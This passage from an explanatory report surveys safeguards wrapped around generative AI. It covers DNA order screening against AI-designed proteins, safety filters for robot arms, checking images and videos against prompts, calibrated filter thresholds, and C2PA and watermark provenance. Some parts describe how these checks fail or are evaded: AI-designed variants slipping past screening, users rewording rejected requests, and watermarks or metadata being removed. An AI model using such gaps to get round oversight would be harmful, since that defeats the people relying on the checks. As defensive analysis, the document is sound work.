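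Screening by function tries to predict what the protein would do, for example from its likely structure or from patterns in proteins whose activity is known. In principle, this could clear the harmless gene and flag an unfamiliar protein with a dangerous activity. But the predictions are hard to test, because the surest test is to make the protein and measure its activity, and screening is meant to keep people from making the most dangerous proteins.

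The Microsoft-led study *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested how well suppliers' screening tools detect AI-designed variants of proteins of concern. The team created the variants with open-source design software. The tools could not detect them reliably, and thousands passed. The team then developed and deployed updates that greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the original protein.

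Those variants matter most because a redesigned protein that no longer works poses little danger. But the judgment about which variants would work is itself a prediction. The updated tools still depend on knowledge of existing proteins. In a comment collected by the Science Media Centre, an expert described predicting entirely new proteins of concern as a significant future challenge.

### Who has to screen

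The American government first issued screening guidance in 2010 as a voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A 2024 framework required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that screen, but an executive order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace it. The framework's standard was due to shift from resemblance to function on 13 October 2026. Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that, less than two weeks before that date, the government had not issued the guidance suppliers needed to apply the new standard.

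On 5 November, the White House replaced the framework with a new policy, NSTM-6, which takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, describes the main requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 or more letters. They must also use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, so it will largely determine how far American screening moves from checking what a sequence resembles to checking what it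 does.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. These machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Radical Numerics, a start-up, says its model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to a *Wired* story summarised by Homeland Security News Wire. Such a model might suit offline machines, but an operator would first need independent figures for how often it misses pathogens and how often it blocks harmless jobs.

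A grantee that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to extend the requirement to all suppliers by merging two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197.

An American law would still leave out much of the world, including China, which has about 34% of DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that access to the American market may lead foreign suppliers to screen even without a treaty. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set two targets for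 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this area: more than 80% of providers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests.

### Safeguards in the design models

Some biological models produce DNA or RNA sequences instead of text. Scientists have already used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria but not humans, as RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) notes. As a safeguard, developers can leave risky material out of the training data. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, did this with Evo 2, an open-weight model from 2025, by excluding the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

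Like the filtering of Stable Diffusion's training data, this safeguard remains in place when someone downloads the model, though further training may undo it. The filtering may also make the model less useful for legitimate work on vaccines. A company that hosts a design model can also verify its users and run the suppliers' screening software on each design before releasing it. The screening would be an ordinary output check, subject to the software's errors.

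American rules focus on the physical step. A policy from July 2026 prohibits dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful. According to *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026), the policy permits purely computational work unless it involves an "entity of concern". The White House will convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology.

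### Keeping a robot away from a wall

For robot movements, a wrapper can often calculate the effect of a command before the robot carries it out. A control-barrier filter does this with a function h that measures the safety margin. It is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter replaces the model's command with the nearest one that doesn't use up the margin too quickly. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, write this as an optimisation problem, which in its simplest form is:

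u_safe = the u that minimises ‖u − u_model‖², subject to ḣ ≥ −α · h

u_model is the proposed command, ḣ is the margin's rate of change, and α limits how fast the margin may shrink. As in projected diffusion, the filter looks for the nearest permitted point, but it corrects one command at a time.

Suppose a robot is moving straight towards a wall at speed v. The margin is the distance d, which shrinks at speed v, so ḣ = −v. With α = 0.5 per second, the condition becomes

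v ≤ 0.5 · d

When the robot is 1 m from the wall, the filter limits its speed to 0.5 m/s. If the model proposes 0.3 m/s, the filter passes the command unchanged, and if it proposes 0.8 m/s, the filter reduces it to 0.5 m/s. At 40 cm, the limit is 0.2 m/s. A robot that starts 1 m away and always moves at the limit is 37 cm from the wall after two seconds and 5 cm after six, and in theory it never touches the wall.

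This guarantee fails if the measured distance is wrong. If the sensor always reads 20 cm too much, the filter still permits 0.1 m/s when the robot is touching the wall. The guarantee also fails if the obstacle moves and the filter doesn't account for it. When the obstacle approaches at speed w, the correct limit is v ≤ 0.5 · d − w. With w = 0.2 m/s and a starting distance of 1 m, a robot moving as fast as the original rule allows collides after about 2.5 seconds.

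### Tests on robot policies

Hu and colleagues put such a filter around π0.5, a vision-language-action model that uses flow matching to generate arm movements. At the start of each task, a vision-language model identifies the obstacle most likely to cause a collision. A detector finds it in the camera images, and the software uses depth measurements to enclose it in an ellipsoid. The filter then keeps a second ellipsoid, around the robot's gripper, from touching the first, and adds only 0.36 milliseconds per step.

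The researchers also created SafeLIBERO, a set of 32 simulated scenes with an obstacle near the target or in the robot's path. Three later teams used it or extended it with moving obstacles. Each pair of figures in this table shows the result for π0.5 alone, then with the team's filter.

| Study | Obstacles | Parts protected | Collisions | Task success | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
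| Hu and colleagues | still | gripper | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% | not reported |
| Park and colleagues | moving | gripper | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% | 21.4% → 55.8% |
| Agarwal | mostly moving | gripper, wrist, forearm | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 29.4% → 50.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | still | whole arm and held object | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% | 18.3% → 52.1% |

The teams used different scenes and definitions of a collision, so comparing the pair within each row is more informative than comparing rows. All four filters prevented most collisions without lowering average task success by much, and two raised it. One reason for the gain is that an unfiltered robot often knocks over an obstacle, which then hides the object the robot is supposed to pick up.

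*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of out-of-date information by comparing its own filter, which locates every object again at each step, with one that received the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. With still obstacles, the second filter had fewer collisions on average (21% compared with 27%). With moving obstacles, the second filter had collisions in 71% of attempts, almost as many as with no filter.

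Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, measured how much each source of error reduces protection. In one moving-obstacle test, the collision rate fell from 46.0% without a filter to 30.3% when the filter used an obstacle position fixed at the start, 22.4% with camera tracking and 18.4% with exact information. Perception error can't explain the remaining 18.4%. The filter only approximates how the arm's parts will move, and it leaves the elbow and upper arm unprotected. The test also counts any disturbance of the obstacle by more than a millimetre as a collision, even without contact.

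A real robot arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 attempts with the filter and 13 without. The difference in contacts is large, although there were only 16 attempts in each condition.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ellipsoids with a map of all the occupied space around the robot. It solves Poisson's equation over the free space to get a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive elsewhere. This function serves as h for obstacles of any shape. The filter applies the rule to hundreds of points on the arm and on any object the robot is holding. Without the points on the held object, collisions rose from 8.8% to 23.3%.

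This fuller protection lowered success on the tasks that vary the target object from 49.5% to 39.0%. In some failures, the filter had pushed the robot off its path, and the model then tried to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. Even so, success without a collision rose from 20.8% to 38.2%, because many of the unfiltered successes had involved a collision.

The team also ran the filter on a real arm while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. The arm completed two placements, and the calculated margin stayed positive throughout. The map updates 40 times a second, so an object moving at 2 m/s travels 5 cm between updates. A fast enough object could also require the arm to retreat faster than its motors allow.

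### Simulating the next few moments

The rule v ≤ 0.5 · d assumes the robot can change speed instantly. A heavy robot needs room to brake, so a command can be harmless now but make a collision unavoidable. Ramnauth and colleagues describe filters that deal with this by simulating a command's consequences over a short period, sometimes under worst-case assumptions. Engineers have used related calculations to restrict the actions of self-driving cars.

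Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s, can slow down by 1 m/s every second and receives a new command every 0.1 seconds. It needs 0.5 m to stop. Before accepting a command to continue, the filter simulates 0.1 seconds of movement followed by full braking, which together cover 0.6 m. If the wall is 0.62 m away, the filter accepts the command. At the next step the wall is 0.52 m away, so the filter rejects a command to continue and brakes. The robot stops 2 cm from the wall. The filter always keeps a safe stop available, provided the brakes work as the simulation assumes.

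This design needs a fallback, which Ramnauth and colleagues describe as a simpler, more conservative controller with safety properties that engineers understand well. The filters in the table differ in what they do when no command satisfies all the conditions. Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop. Agarwal's current version carries out the model's original command and records the event, so it offers no protection in those cases. An emergency stop can also be unsafe, for example when the arm is holding a pan over a flame.

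### When nobody can write the limit down

A barrier filter works well when the wrapper has the positions of the robot and everything around it, a model of how the robot will respond to a command, and a definition of the states to avoid. A supplier that screens DNA knows the ordered sequence exactly, while a robot's camera gives only an incomplete view of a cluttered table. But no equation predicts the sequence's effects in an organism, and nobody has a complete list of harmful functions. The supplier also decides only once, before shipping, whereas a robot filter can use new measurements to correct the next command a fraction of a second later.

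A robot can also cause harm that its filter has no rule against. The filters in the table prevent contact with obstacles, but a robot could carry a full cup of coffee over a laptop, or point a knife at somebody, without hitting either. An engineer could write a rule about the angle of the knife. A rule against spills would be harder to write, because spills depend on how the cup's contents shift.

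Researchers have therefore begun to train models to estimate the margin from examples. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tests this on a real robot lifting an open bag without spilling its contents. From two of the starting positions, the learned filter reduced spills and increased successful lifts, while the other filters reduced spills partly by making the robot stall.

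A learned margin can be wrong in unfamiliar situations, so it doesn't provide the guarantee that a known distance does. It also depends on perception. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes filters that take their safety rule as a written instruction. The filters reduced collisions, but they worked more reliably when they received the exact positions of the obstacles. With camera images, collision rates remained high on one grasping task and one wiping task.

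## Can an output be verified against a written specification?

If an electrician asked for a wiring diagram, a blank picture would pass any check for forbidden content. So would a diagram with two wires swapped, which could start a fire. To catch such errors, a wrapper has to compare the output with what the user asked for. This requires a specification, which states the output's requirements precisely enough for a procedure to test them. A content policy is the same for every request, but the wrapper usually has to derive a new specification from each prompt.

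### Turning a prompt into questions

Suppose the prompt is "two red cups left of a bowl". If the wrapper uses a vision-language model to judge whether the picture matches, it gets a single verdict that doesn't identify what is wrong. *TIFA* (2023) splits the check into short questions. A language model writes the questions and their expected answers, a vision-language model answers them from the picture, and the score is the share of answers that match. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (2023) adds dependencies between the questions. The cups can't be red if there are no cups, so a "no" to whether there are cups also settles whether they are red.

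*GenEval* (2023) uses an object detector instead. The detector outlines the cups and the bowl, and software counts the outlines and compares their coordinates to decide which object is on the left. CLIP, the model behind Stable Diffusion's safety checker, identifies the colours. These rules are explicit but crude. A correct picture of a suitcase under a table would probably fail because the two outlines overlap too much.

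GenEval agreed with people on 83% of pictures when it came out, but its detector makes more mistakes on pictures from newer generators. For *GenEval 2* (2025), Kamath, Chang and colleagues had people judge pictures that eight generators made from GenEval's prompts. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, GenEval accepted 44.8% of the pictures and people accepted 42.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2025, GenEval accepted 75.4% and people accepted 93.1%, so GenEval must have failed at least 19% of the pictures that people accepted. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct, though these verdicts also come from a model. In a wrapper, this drift would cause more false blocks as the generator improved.

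Kamath and colleagues' replacement, Soft-TIFA, asks one question per element of the prompt and uses the probability of the expected answer instead of a plain yes or no. For a picture with the cups on the wrong side of the bowl, the probabilities might be:

| Question | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Are there cups? | 0.98 |
| Are there two of them? | 0.95 |
| Are they red? | 0.97 |
| Is there a bowl? | 0.99 |
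| Are the cups left of the bowl? | 0.20 |

To judge the whole prompt, Soft-TIFA takes the geometric mean of the N probabilities:

score = (p₁ · p₂ · ... · p_N)^(1/N)

The geometric mean is 0.71, compared with 0.82 for an ordinary average, because one low value lowers it more. In a test against human verdicts, Soft-TIFA scored a correct picture above an incorrect one in 94.5% of pairs, compared with 91.6% for TIFA. The operator still can't determine where to set the threshold from a good ranking alone. Soft-TIFA's average score for Gemini's pictures was 44.6%, but people accepted only 31.0% of them, so the score is not the probability that a picture is right.

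Long prompts are difficult for both the generator and the checker. The best generator in the study got 85.3% of individual elements right but only 35.8% of whole prompts, which had three to ten elements each. The checker's errors accumulate in the same way. If it answers each question correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten questions about a perfect picture right only 60% of the time. A wrapper that required a picture to pass all ten questions would therefore block 40% of perfect pictures.

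### Counting, position and negation

Vision-language models are poor at counting many objects at a glance. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) contains 801 prompts that are hard for current generators, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131. On 117 difficult questions about the resulting pictures, a model's direct answers matched people's 68.4% of the time. Agreement rose to 91.5% when the model collected evidence before answering. For the dice, it draws a box around each one, checks whether the boxes fit, and redraws them if they don't. An ordinary program then counts the boxes and adds up the numbers.

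If the model can't place the boxes, the procedure gives no score. A wrapper could also withhold the score and send the picture to a person. But the procedure needs many model calls, an average of 59.5 per picture.

Generators often get positions wrong. In Kamath and colleagues' study, Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but placed them correctly only 60% of the time. Soft-TIFA's scores for positions broadly matched people's judgments, but it marked verbs such as "chasing" wrong more often than people did. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026), a model's scores for 500 pictures had a rank correlation of 0.87 with human ratings, but agreement was weaker on pictures that depended on text and fine layout.

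Negation causes problems both in generating images and in checking them. Prachi J (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, found in 916,272 pictures from six models that generators often draw what a prompt excludes. Checkers based on CLIP may miss these errors, because CLIP typically fails to register the "no" in "a plain blue shirt with no logos", according to Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*. They also find that multimodal language models usually handle simple yes/no questions about a picture well. A wrapper can therefore ask such a model "Is there a logo on the shirt?" and check that the answer is "no", so that the wrapper's code handles the negation instead of the model.

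The checking model may report a logo that isn't there, and *NegT2IBench* (2026) notes that this makes the checker's errors hard to distinguish from the generator's. The benchmark also requires every named object to be present, because otherwise an empty picture would satisfy "no logos".

### Writing "before" as a formula

Questions about single frames can't test the order of events in a video. Temporal logic can, because it has operators for time, including □ (always), ◇ (eventually) and U (until). Take the prompt "the car stops before the child crosses". If s means that the car is stationary and c that the child is crossing, the formula is

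(¬c U s) ∧ ◇c

The first part requires that the child not be crossing until the car has stopped. The second requires the child to cross at some point, because otherwise a video without a child would pass. Writing the formula exposes a gap in the prompt, since a video in which the car stops, starts again and drives at the child would satisfy it. To exclude that, the operator can add □(c → s), which requires the car to be stationary whenever the child is crossing.

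Sharan, Choi and colleagues (2024) automated this approach in a system called NeuS-V, described in *Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification*. One of their motives was the use of generated video to train self-driving cars, where a truck that changes lanes at the wrong moment could teach the car the wrong response. A language model turns the prompt into propositions and a formula. A vision-language model then estimates how likely each proposition is to be true in each short window of frames.

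The software uses these estimates to build an automaton in which each state is one combination of true and false propositions. The probability of entering a state is the product of the matching estimates. A program called a model checker then computes the total probability of all paths through the automaton that satisfy the formula.

Suppose a video has three windows, with these estimates:

| Window | Car is stationary (s) | Child is crossing (c) |
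|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 |

The formula holds if the child isn't crossing in the first window and is crossing in the third, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the detector mistakes a child waiting at the kerb for one who is crossing, and gives c a probability of 0.8 in the first window, the result falls to 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, although the video hasn't changed. The model checker calculates correctly both times, but its result is a proof about the detector's estimates and applies to the video only as far as those estimates are right.

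NeuS-V then converts the probability into a rank among a large sample of generated videos and averages four of these ranks, one each for objects, positions, actions and overall consistency. A final score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean the video has an 80% chance of matching the prompt.

### How well the formulas match human judgment

Sharan and colleagues compared NeuS-V with human ratings of videos from four generators, using 160 prompts. The correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 across the generators, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The choice of detector made a large difference. When the detector received one frame at a time, the correlation was 0.29 to 0.51 with one vision-language model and −0.02 to 0.16 with another. NeuS-V also doesn't penalize content the prompt didn't request, so a second car could suddenly appear without lowering the score.

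Do, Le and colleagues (2026) retested NeuS-V in *FVScore* and compared it with their own system and with Gemini 3 Flash, which judged each video several times without a formula. The table shows each method's correlation with human ratings of how well the videos matched their prompts.

| Test set | NeuS-V | Gemini 3 Flash | FVScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalCrafter | 0.217 | 0.691 | 0.734 |
| VideoFeedback | 0.151 | 0.428 | 0.564 |
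| VideoFeedback2 | 0.164 | 0.615 | 0.705 |
| FVBench (the team's own) | 0.263 | 0.360 | 0.579 |

Do and colleagues blame the way NeuS-V combines its estimates. To test whether a condition "always" holds, it multiplies the estimates for all the windows. If the detector is 98% confident in every window, the product is 55% after 30 windows and 30% after 60, so longer videos score worse even if nothing goes wrong in them.

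FVScore also breaks the prompt into propositions with temporal operators, but it scores "always" by the average estimate and "eventually" by the highest. When the team put strict operators back into an uncalibrated version of FVScore, its correlation on FVBench fell from 0.550 to 0.091. The team changed only the operators, so the detectors can't have caused the drop.

Under the softer rule, a video still averages about 98% on "the child is never in front of a moving car" when the child is in front of one in one window out of 60. FVScore also uses a model to discard violations that it predicts people wouldn't notice. That brings the scores closer to human ratings, but a violation that viewers overlook could still matter to an engineer who trains a car on the video. A higher correlation with ratings therefore doesn't prove that the verification is better.

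The specification may also be wrong. Annotators judged 96% to 97% of the propositions FVScore took from prompts to be faithful, compared with 83% to 89% of the unstated physical rules it inferred from the videos.

Later systems apply NeuS-V's method to other tasks. *NeuS-QA* (2025) answers questions about long videos, and *RT-NeuS* (2026) aims to do so in real time. *We'll Fix it in Post* (2025) finds the proposition that a generated video satisfies least well and regenerates the affected part. A wrapper could repeat this until the score is high enough, but it would accept some videos that the detector had misread.

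### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Whatever the check measures, the operator has to decide how strict to make it. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) provides a rule that limits the average miss rate even if the detector is poor. The operator collects n outputs that should fail the check and measures the share R(λ) that the check misses at each level of strictness λ. The operator then raises λ until

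n/(n+1) · R(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable miss rate. With 999 calibration cases, a target of 1% and m misses, the condition becomes (m + 1) / 1,000 ≤ 0.01, so the check may miss at most 9 cases.

The extra 1 counts the next case as a miss in advance. If that case resembles the other 999, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. At most 10 of the 1,000 are misses, so the probability of missing the next case is at most 1%. With fewer than 99 calibration cases, even a check with no misses can't meet a 1% target.

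The choice of calibration cases determines what the guarantee means. If the operator used 999 ordinary pictures and only one in 1,000 broke the policy, a check that blocked nothing would miss about one and easily meet the target. To limit the share of violating pictures that get through, the operator has to calibrate on violating pictures.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If the scores have no ties and the operator accepts exactly 9 misses in 999, the true miss rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. A low overall miss rate can also hide a high rate in one category. OpenAI's check missed 22% of violating pictures that concerned wrongdoing. If such pictures made up 3% of all violating pictures, those misses would add only 0.66 percentage points to the overall rate.

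This rule does not limit false blocks, so an operator with a poor detector may have to block almost everything to reach the target. The rule also assumes that a stricter setting never turns a catch into a miss. A simple threshold meets this condition, but a wrapper that rewrites prompts might not, because a stricter setting could replace a picture the check would have caught with one it misses. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) covers such cases but must allow an additional error of order √(log m / n), where m is now the number of settings compared. With 100 settings and 999 cases, that expression is about 0.07, several times the 1% target, although the actual bound also depends on a constant.

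### When users adapt

The assumption most likely to fail is that future cases resemble the calibration cases. The theory requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Users undermine this when they adapt to the filter. Someone whose request fails may reword it, try again and tell others what worked, so the cases that arrive after launch depend on what the filter missed before.

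Suppose a check misses 0.5% of one kind of violating picture and 20% of another, and the second kind makes up 2.5% of the calibration cases. The average miss rate is just under 1%. If users learn which requests succeed and the second kind grows to half of all violations, the average rises to about 10% without any change to the check. An update to the generator can also raise the miss rate, as when OpenAI's image check caught a smaller share of violations in thinking mode.

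The operator can recalibrate with recent cases, but somebody has to label those cases, and they must include violations that the check passed. By the time the new threshold is in place, users may have changed their requests again. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that break the assumption, but an operator would probably still need some evidence of how the requests are changing.

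### Proofs and estimates

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, so the operator only has to check those assumptions. An estimate can be wrong even if every step worked as intended.

| Claim | What supports it | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The payment fits the schema | proof | an engine that enforces only part of the schema |
| The robot arm stays clear of the wall | proof | a wrong distance measurement or weak brakes |
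| The check misses at most 1% of violating pictures on average | proof | new cases that differ from the calibration cases |
| The cups are left of the bowl | estimate | a model that misreads the picture |
| The car stops before the child crosses | exact calculation from estimates | a detector error or a badly written formula |
| The person shown agreed to the picture | a record outside the picture | a missing or forged record |
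| The event shown took place | comparison with outside evidence | missing or false evidence |

Some claims can be proved rather than estimated if the output takes another form. Hu and colleagues also had language models draw by writing code. GPT-6 Astra fully satisfied 40.5% of the scored prompts this way, compared with 23.9% for the best image generator, though its pictures were less attractive than those of some image generators. When a drawing is a program, a wrapper can read the coordinates of the cups and the bowl from the file and check "left of" by comparing two numbers, but it can still only estimate whether the shapes look like cups.

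Changing the format would not make what a picture conveys verifiable in the same way. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) compared two automatic methods of identifying the values expressed in generated pictures with the majority view of human reviewers. One method missed 54 of the 73 cases that its reviewers found, and the other missed 45 of 97. The majority view is itself only a standard for comparison, because nobody has a formula for what a picture means.

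## What can be verified after an output has left the system?

The wrapper can't block or change a file once the user has it, but it can embed evidence of the file's origin beforehand. This evidence, called provenance, shows that a given system produced the file, but not that the content is true or acceptable.

OpenAI warns that its mark doesn't show how much of the content its tools generated or edited. If a newspaper finds the mark in the fake picture of a Senate candidate with Jeffrey Epstein that NewsGuard got from ChatGPT, the editors have good reason not to print it as a photograph. But a photograph of a real car crash can carry the same mark if someone has asked ChatGPT to brighten it.

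### Signed metadata

The most detailed kind of provenance is a signed record, called a manifest, inside the file. It lists facts such as which tool made the file and when. The open standard for manifests is C2PA, named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

To create a signed manifest, the operator's software computes a hash of the image data, which is a number, typically 256 bits long, that almost any change to the data would alter. The software puts the hash in the manifest and signs the manifest with a private key that only the operator has. It also adds a certificate that links the matching public key to the operator.

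Anyone can then check the file with software that recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest, tests the signature with the public key, and looks up whether a trusted authority issued the certificate. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, includes a sample result that marks a picture as "trusted" and lists the issuer, the model and the time of generation. The signature proves who made the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is true, because an operator can sign a false statement.

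The manifest is easy to lose. A screenshot copies only the pixels, and a messaging app that compresses a picture often writes a new file without the manifest. If the app kept the old manifest, the hash would no longer match the picture and the check would fail. Editing software that supports C2PA can sign a new manifest that records the edit and refers to the earlier one, but this preserves the history only if every program that changes the file does the same. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing and format changes among the ordinary ways to lose or break the metadata.

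### Hiding a signal in the pixels

A watermark doesn't depend on metadata, because it is part of the content. In a simple design, the operator keeps a secret pattern w that assigns +1 or −1 at random to each of the N numbers in a picture, and adds a small multiple δ of the pattern to the picture. To look for the watermark, the detector subtracts the picture's average value and computes

score = (w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + ... + w_N·x_N) / N

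The picture's content mostly cancels out because the pattern is unrelated to it, leaving a random error of about σ/√N, where σ is the typical distance of a pixel value from the average. The watermark adds δ to the score, because each w multiplied by itself is 1.

A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers, each between 0 and 255. If σ is 50 and the operator changes every number by 1, a marked picture scores about 1, with a random error of about 0.06. A viewer cannot see the change, but the score is about 18 times the random error.

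This simple design fails if someone crops or rotates the picture, because the detector's pattern no longer lines up with the pixels. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder, to deal with this. The encoder changes a picture slightly to embed a message, called the payload. The training software then applies a random edit, such as compression or a crop. The decoder has to determine whether the edited picture contains a watermark and read each bit of the payload. Training reduces the decoder's errors while keeping the encoder's changes too small to see.

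The encoder works on finished pictures, so it is a control wrapper in the ordinary sense and can be applied to any generator's output. By October 2025, Google had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames. Some pictures, such as logos with a few flat colours, leave little room for a hidden signal. Gowal and colleagues note that an operator can choose not to watermark nearly uniform pictures.

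### Sound, and why short texts are harder

Audio also has plenty of room for a watermark. Ten seconds of speech at 24,000 samples a second contain 240,000 numbers, and people don't notice a faint sound that coincides with a louder one at a similar frequency. AudioSeal, an open-source speech watermark that Meta released in 2024, uses an encoder and a decoder much as SynthID does. Its decoder scores every sample separately, so it can locate a generated sentence inserted into a genuine recording. Clip length still matters, and OpenAI, which uses SynthID for audio, says that clips of 10 to 60 seconds generally give the best results.

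A model makes at most 200 choices when it writes a 200-token text, and a reader can see all of them. OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, changes how the model makes those choices. At each step, the system prepares several adjusted versions of the token probabilities, which average out to the original ones. A secret key determines which version the model samples from.

Suppose "big" and "large" are equally likely. One version could raise the probability of "big" to 70%, and the other could do the same for "large". A detector with the key counts how often the text contains the favoured word. Over 200 such choices, a marked text would contain about 140 favoured words and an unmarked one about 100, a clear difference. But a factual answer might have only 20 tokens with a plausible alternative. The counts would then be about 14 and 10, and a detector that allows at most 1% false alarms would find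 only 24% of the marked texts.

Watermarks are harder to detect in text. In OpenAI's own tests, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, textGrain's detector found from 42.2% of watermarked texts in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish. OpenAI later strengthened the watermark in the languages where it was weaker.

### What survives ordinary handling

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs with 30 common types of edit. They set each detector so that it wrongly flagged an average of 0.1% of unmarked pictures. The table gives the share of watermarks that three systems, including Meta's WAM, detected when each edit was at its most severe.

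| Edit | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Loss of quality, as in compression | 99.99% | 99.38% | 100% |
| Spatial changes, as in cropping | 99.97% | 76.04% | 15% to 16% |
| Several edits combined | 98.06% | 55.96% | 27% to 28% |
| Average of all edits | 99.72% | 83.37% | 67% |

SynthID-O's lead may be smaller in other tests, because DeepMind chose the edits and had trained its networks to withstand a wide range of them. Still, the table shows that how well a watermark survives compression is a poor predictor of how well it survives a crop. StegaStamp withstood compression well but left visible flaws in pictures more often than any other system in the study.

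These edits are all digital. Playing a clip through a loudspeaker and recording it with a phone adds echo and room noise and weakens some frequencies, all at once. OpenAI says that noise, compression and format conversion can degrade its watermarks, but it gives no detection rates for audio, with or without re-recording, and the image results can't substitute for them.

Both theory and tests indicate that a sufficiently determined person can remove an invisible watermark, and Gowal and colleagues call perfect security impossible.

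### How often an unmarked picture matches by chance

A detector that checks billions of pictures needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. Suppose it reads 32 bits from each picture and reports a watermark only if they match one fixed code. If the bits it reads from an unmarked picture are like independent tosses of a fair coin, the chance of a match is

(1/2)³² = 1 in 4,294,967,296

In 3 billion unmarked pictures, the expected number of false matches is 3 / 4.29 ≈ 0.7. The probability of at least one is about 50%.

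But requiring an exact match also misses some marked pictures. If editing flips each bit with a probability of 2%, all 32 bits survive in only 52% of pictures. Allowing up to two wrong bits raises the detection rate to 97%, but the detector then accepts 529 codes instead of one, so the expected number of false matches rises to about 370. A longer payload makes this trade-off much easier. With SynthID-O's 136 bits, a detector could allow up to 26 wrong bits and still average less than one false match per trillion unmarked pictures.

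All these figures depend on the coin tosses, and Gowal and colleagues warn that the bits usually don't behave that way. If a decoder tends to read certain bits as 1 in pictures of the sky, for example, a code with those bits will match far more often than the formula predicts. They therefore recommend comparing a picture's score with the scores of n unmarked calibration pictures:

p = (1 + number of calibration pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

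The detector reports a watermark if p is at most α, which limits the false-alarm rate to α for pictures similar to the calibration set. This rule is related to the conformal rule for setting a filter's threshold. Since p can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), the operator would need about 4.3 billion unmarked pictures to support a claim of one false alarm in 4.3 billion. The 0.1% rate in the DeepMind test needs only 999, but it would produce 3 million false alarms in 3 billion unmarked pictures. An operator who scans a whole social network therefore needs a far stricter threshold than the test used, which would detect fewer marked pictures.

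### Who adds the marks

OpenAI began attaching C2PA metadata to its generated images in 2024 and added SynthID watermarks in May 2026. According to OpenAI's system card, images from Images 2.5 carry both, and the model's checks stop most but not all violating images. Since 31 July 2026, OpenAI has also put SynthID watermarks in supported audio from GPT-Live. These watermarks are useful only to someone who later has a recording, so they complement the checks that run during a GPT-Live call.

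On the same day, OpenAI extended its public verification tool from images to audio. A user uploads a file, and the tool reports any OpenAI signal it finds. The signals contain nothing about the user or the prompt, so a match can't reveal who requested a fake. If the tool finds no signal, it doesn't report whether OpenAI's tools made the file.

Other companies have adopted the same marks. Google has worked with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and Nvidia, as well as OpenAI, on the use of SynthID, according to PPC Land (2026), an advertising trade publication. YouTube automatically labels a video as AI-generated if it finds a SynthID watermark or C2PA metadata indicating AI generation.

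### The duty to mark in the European Union

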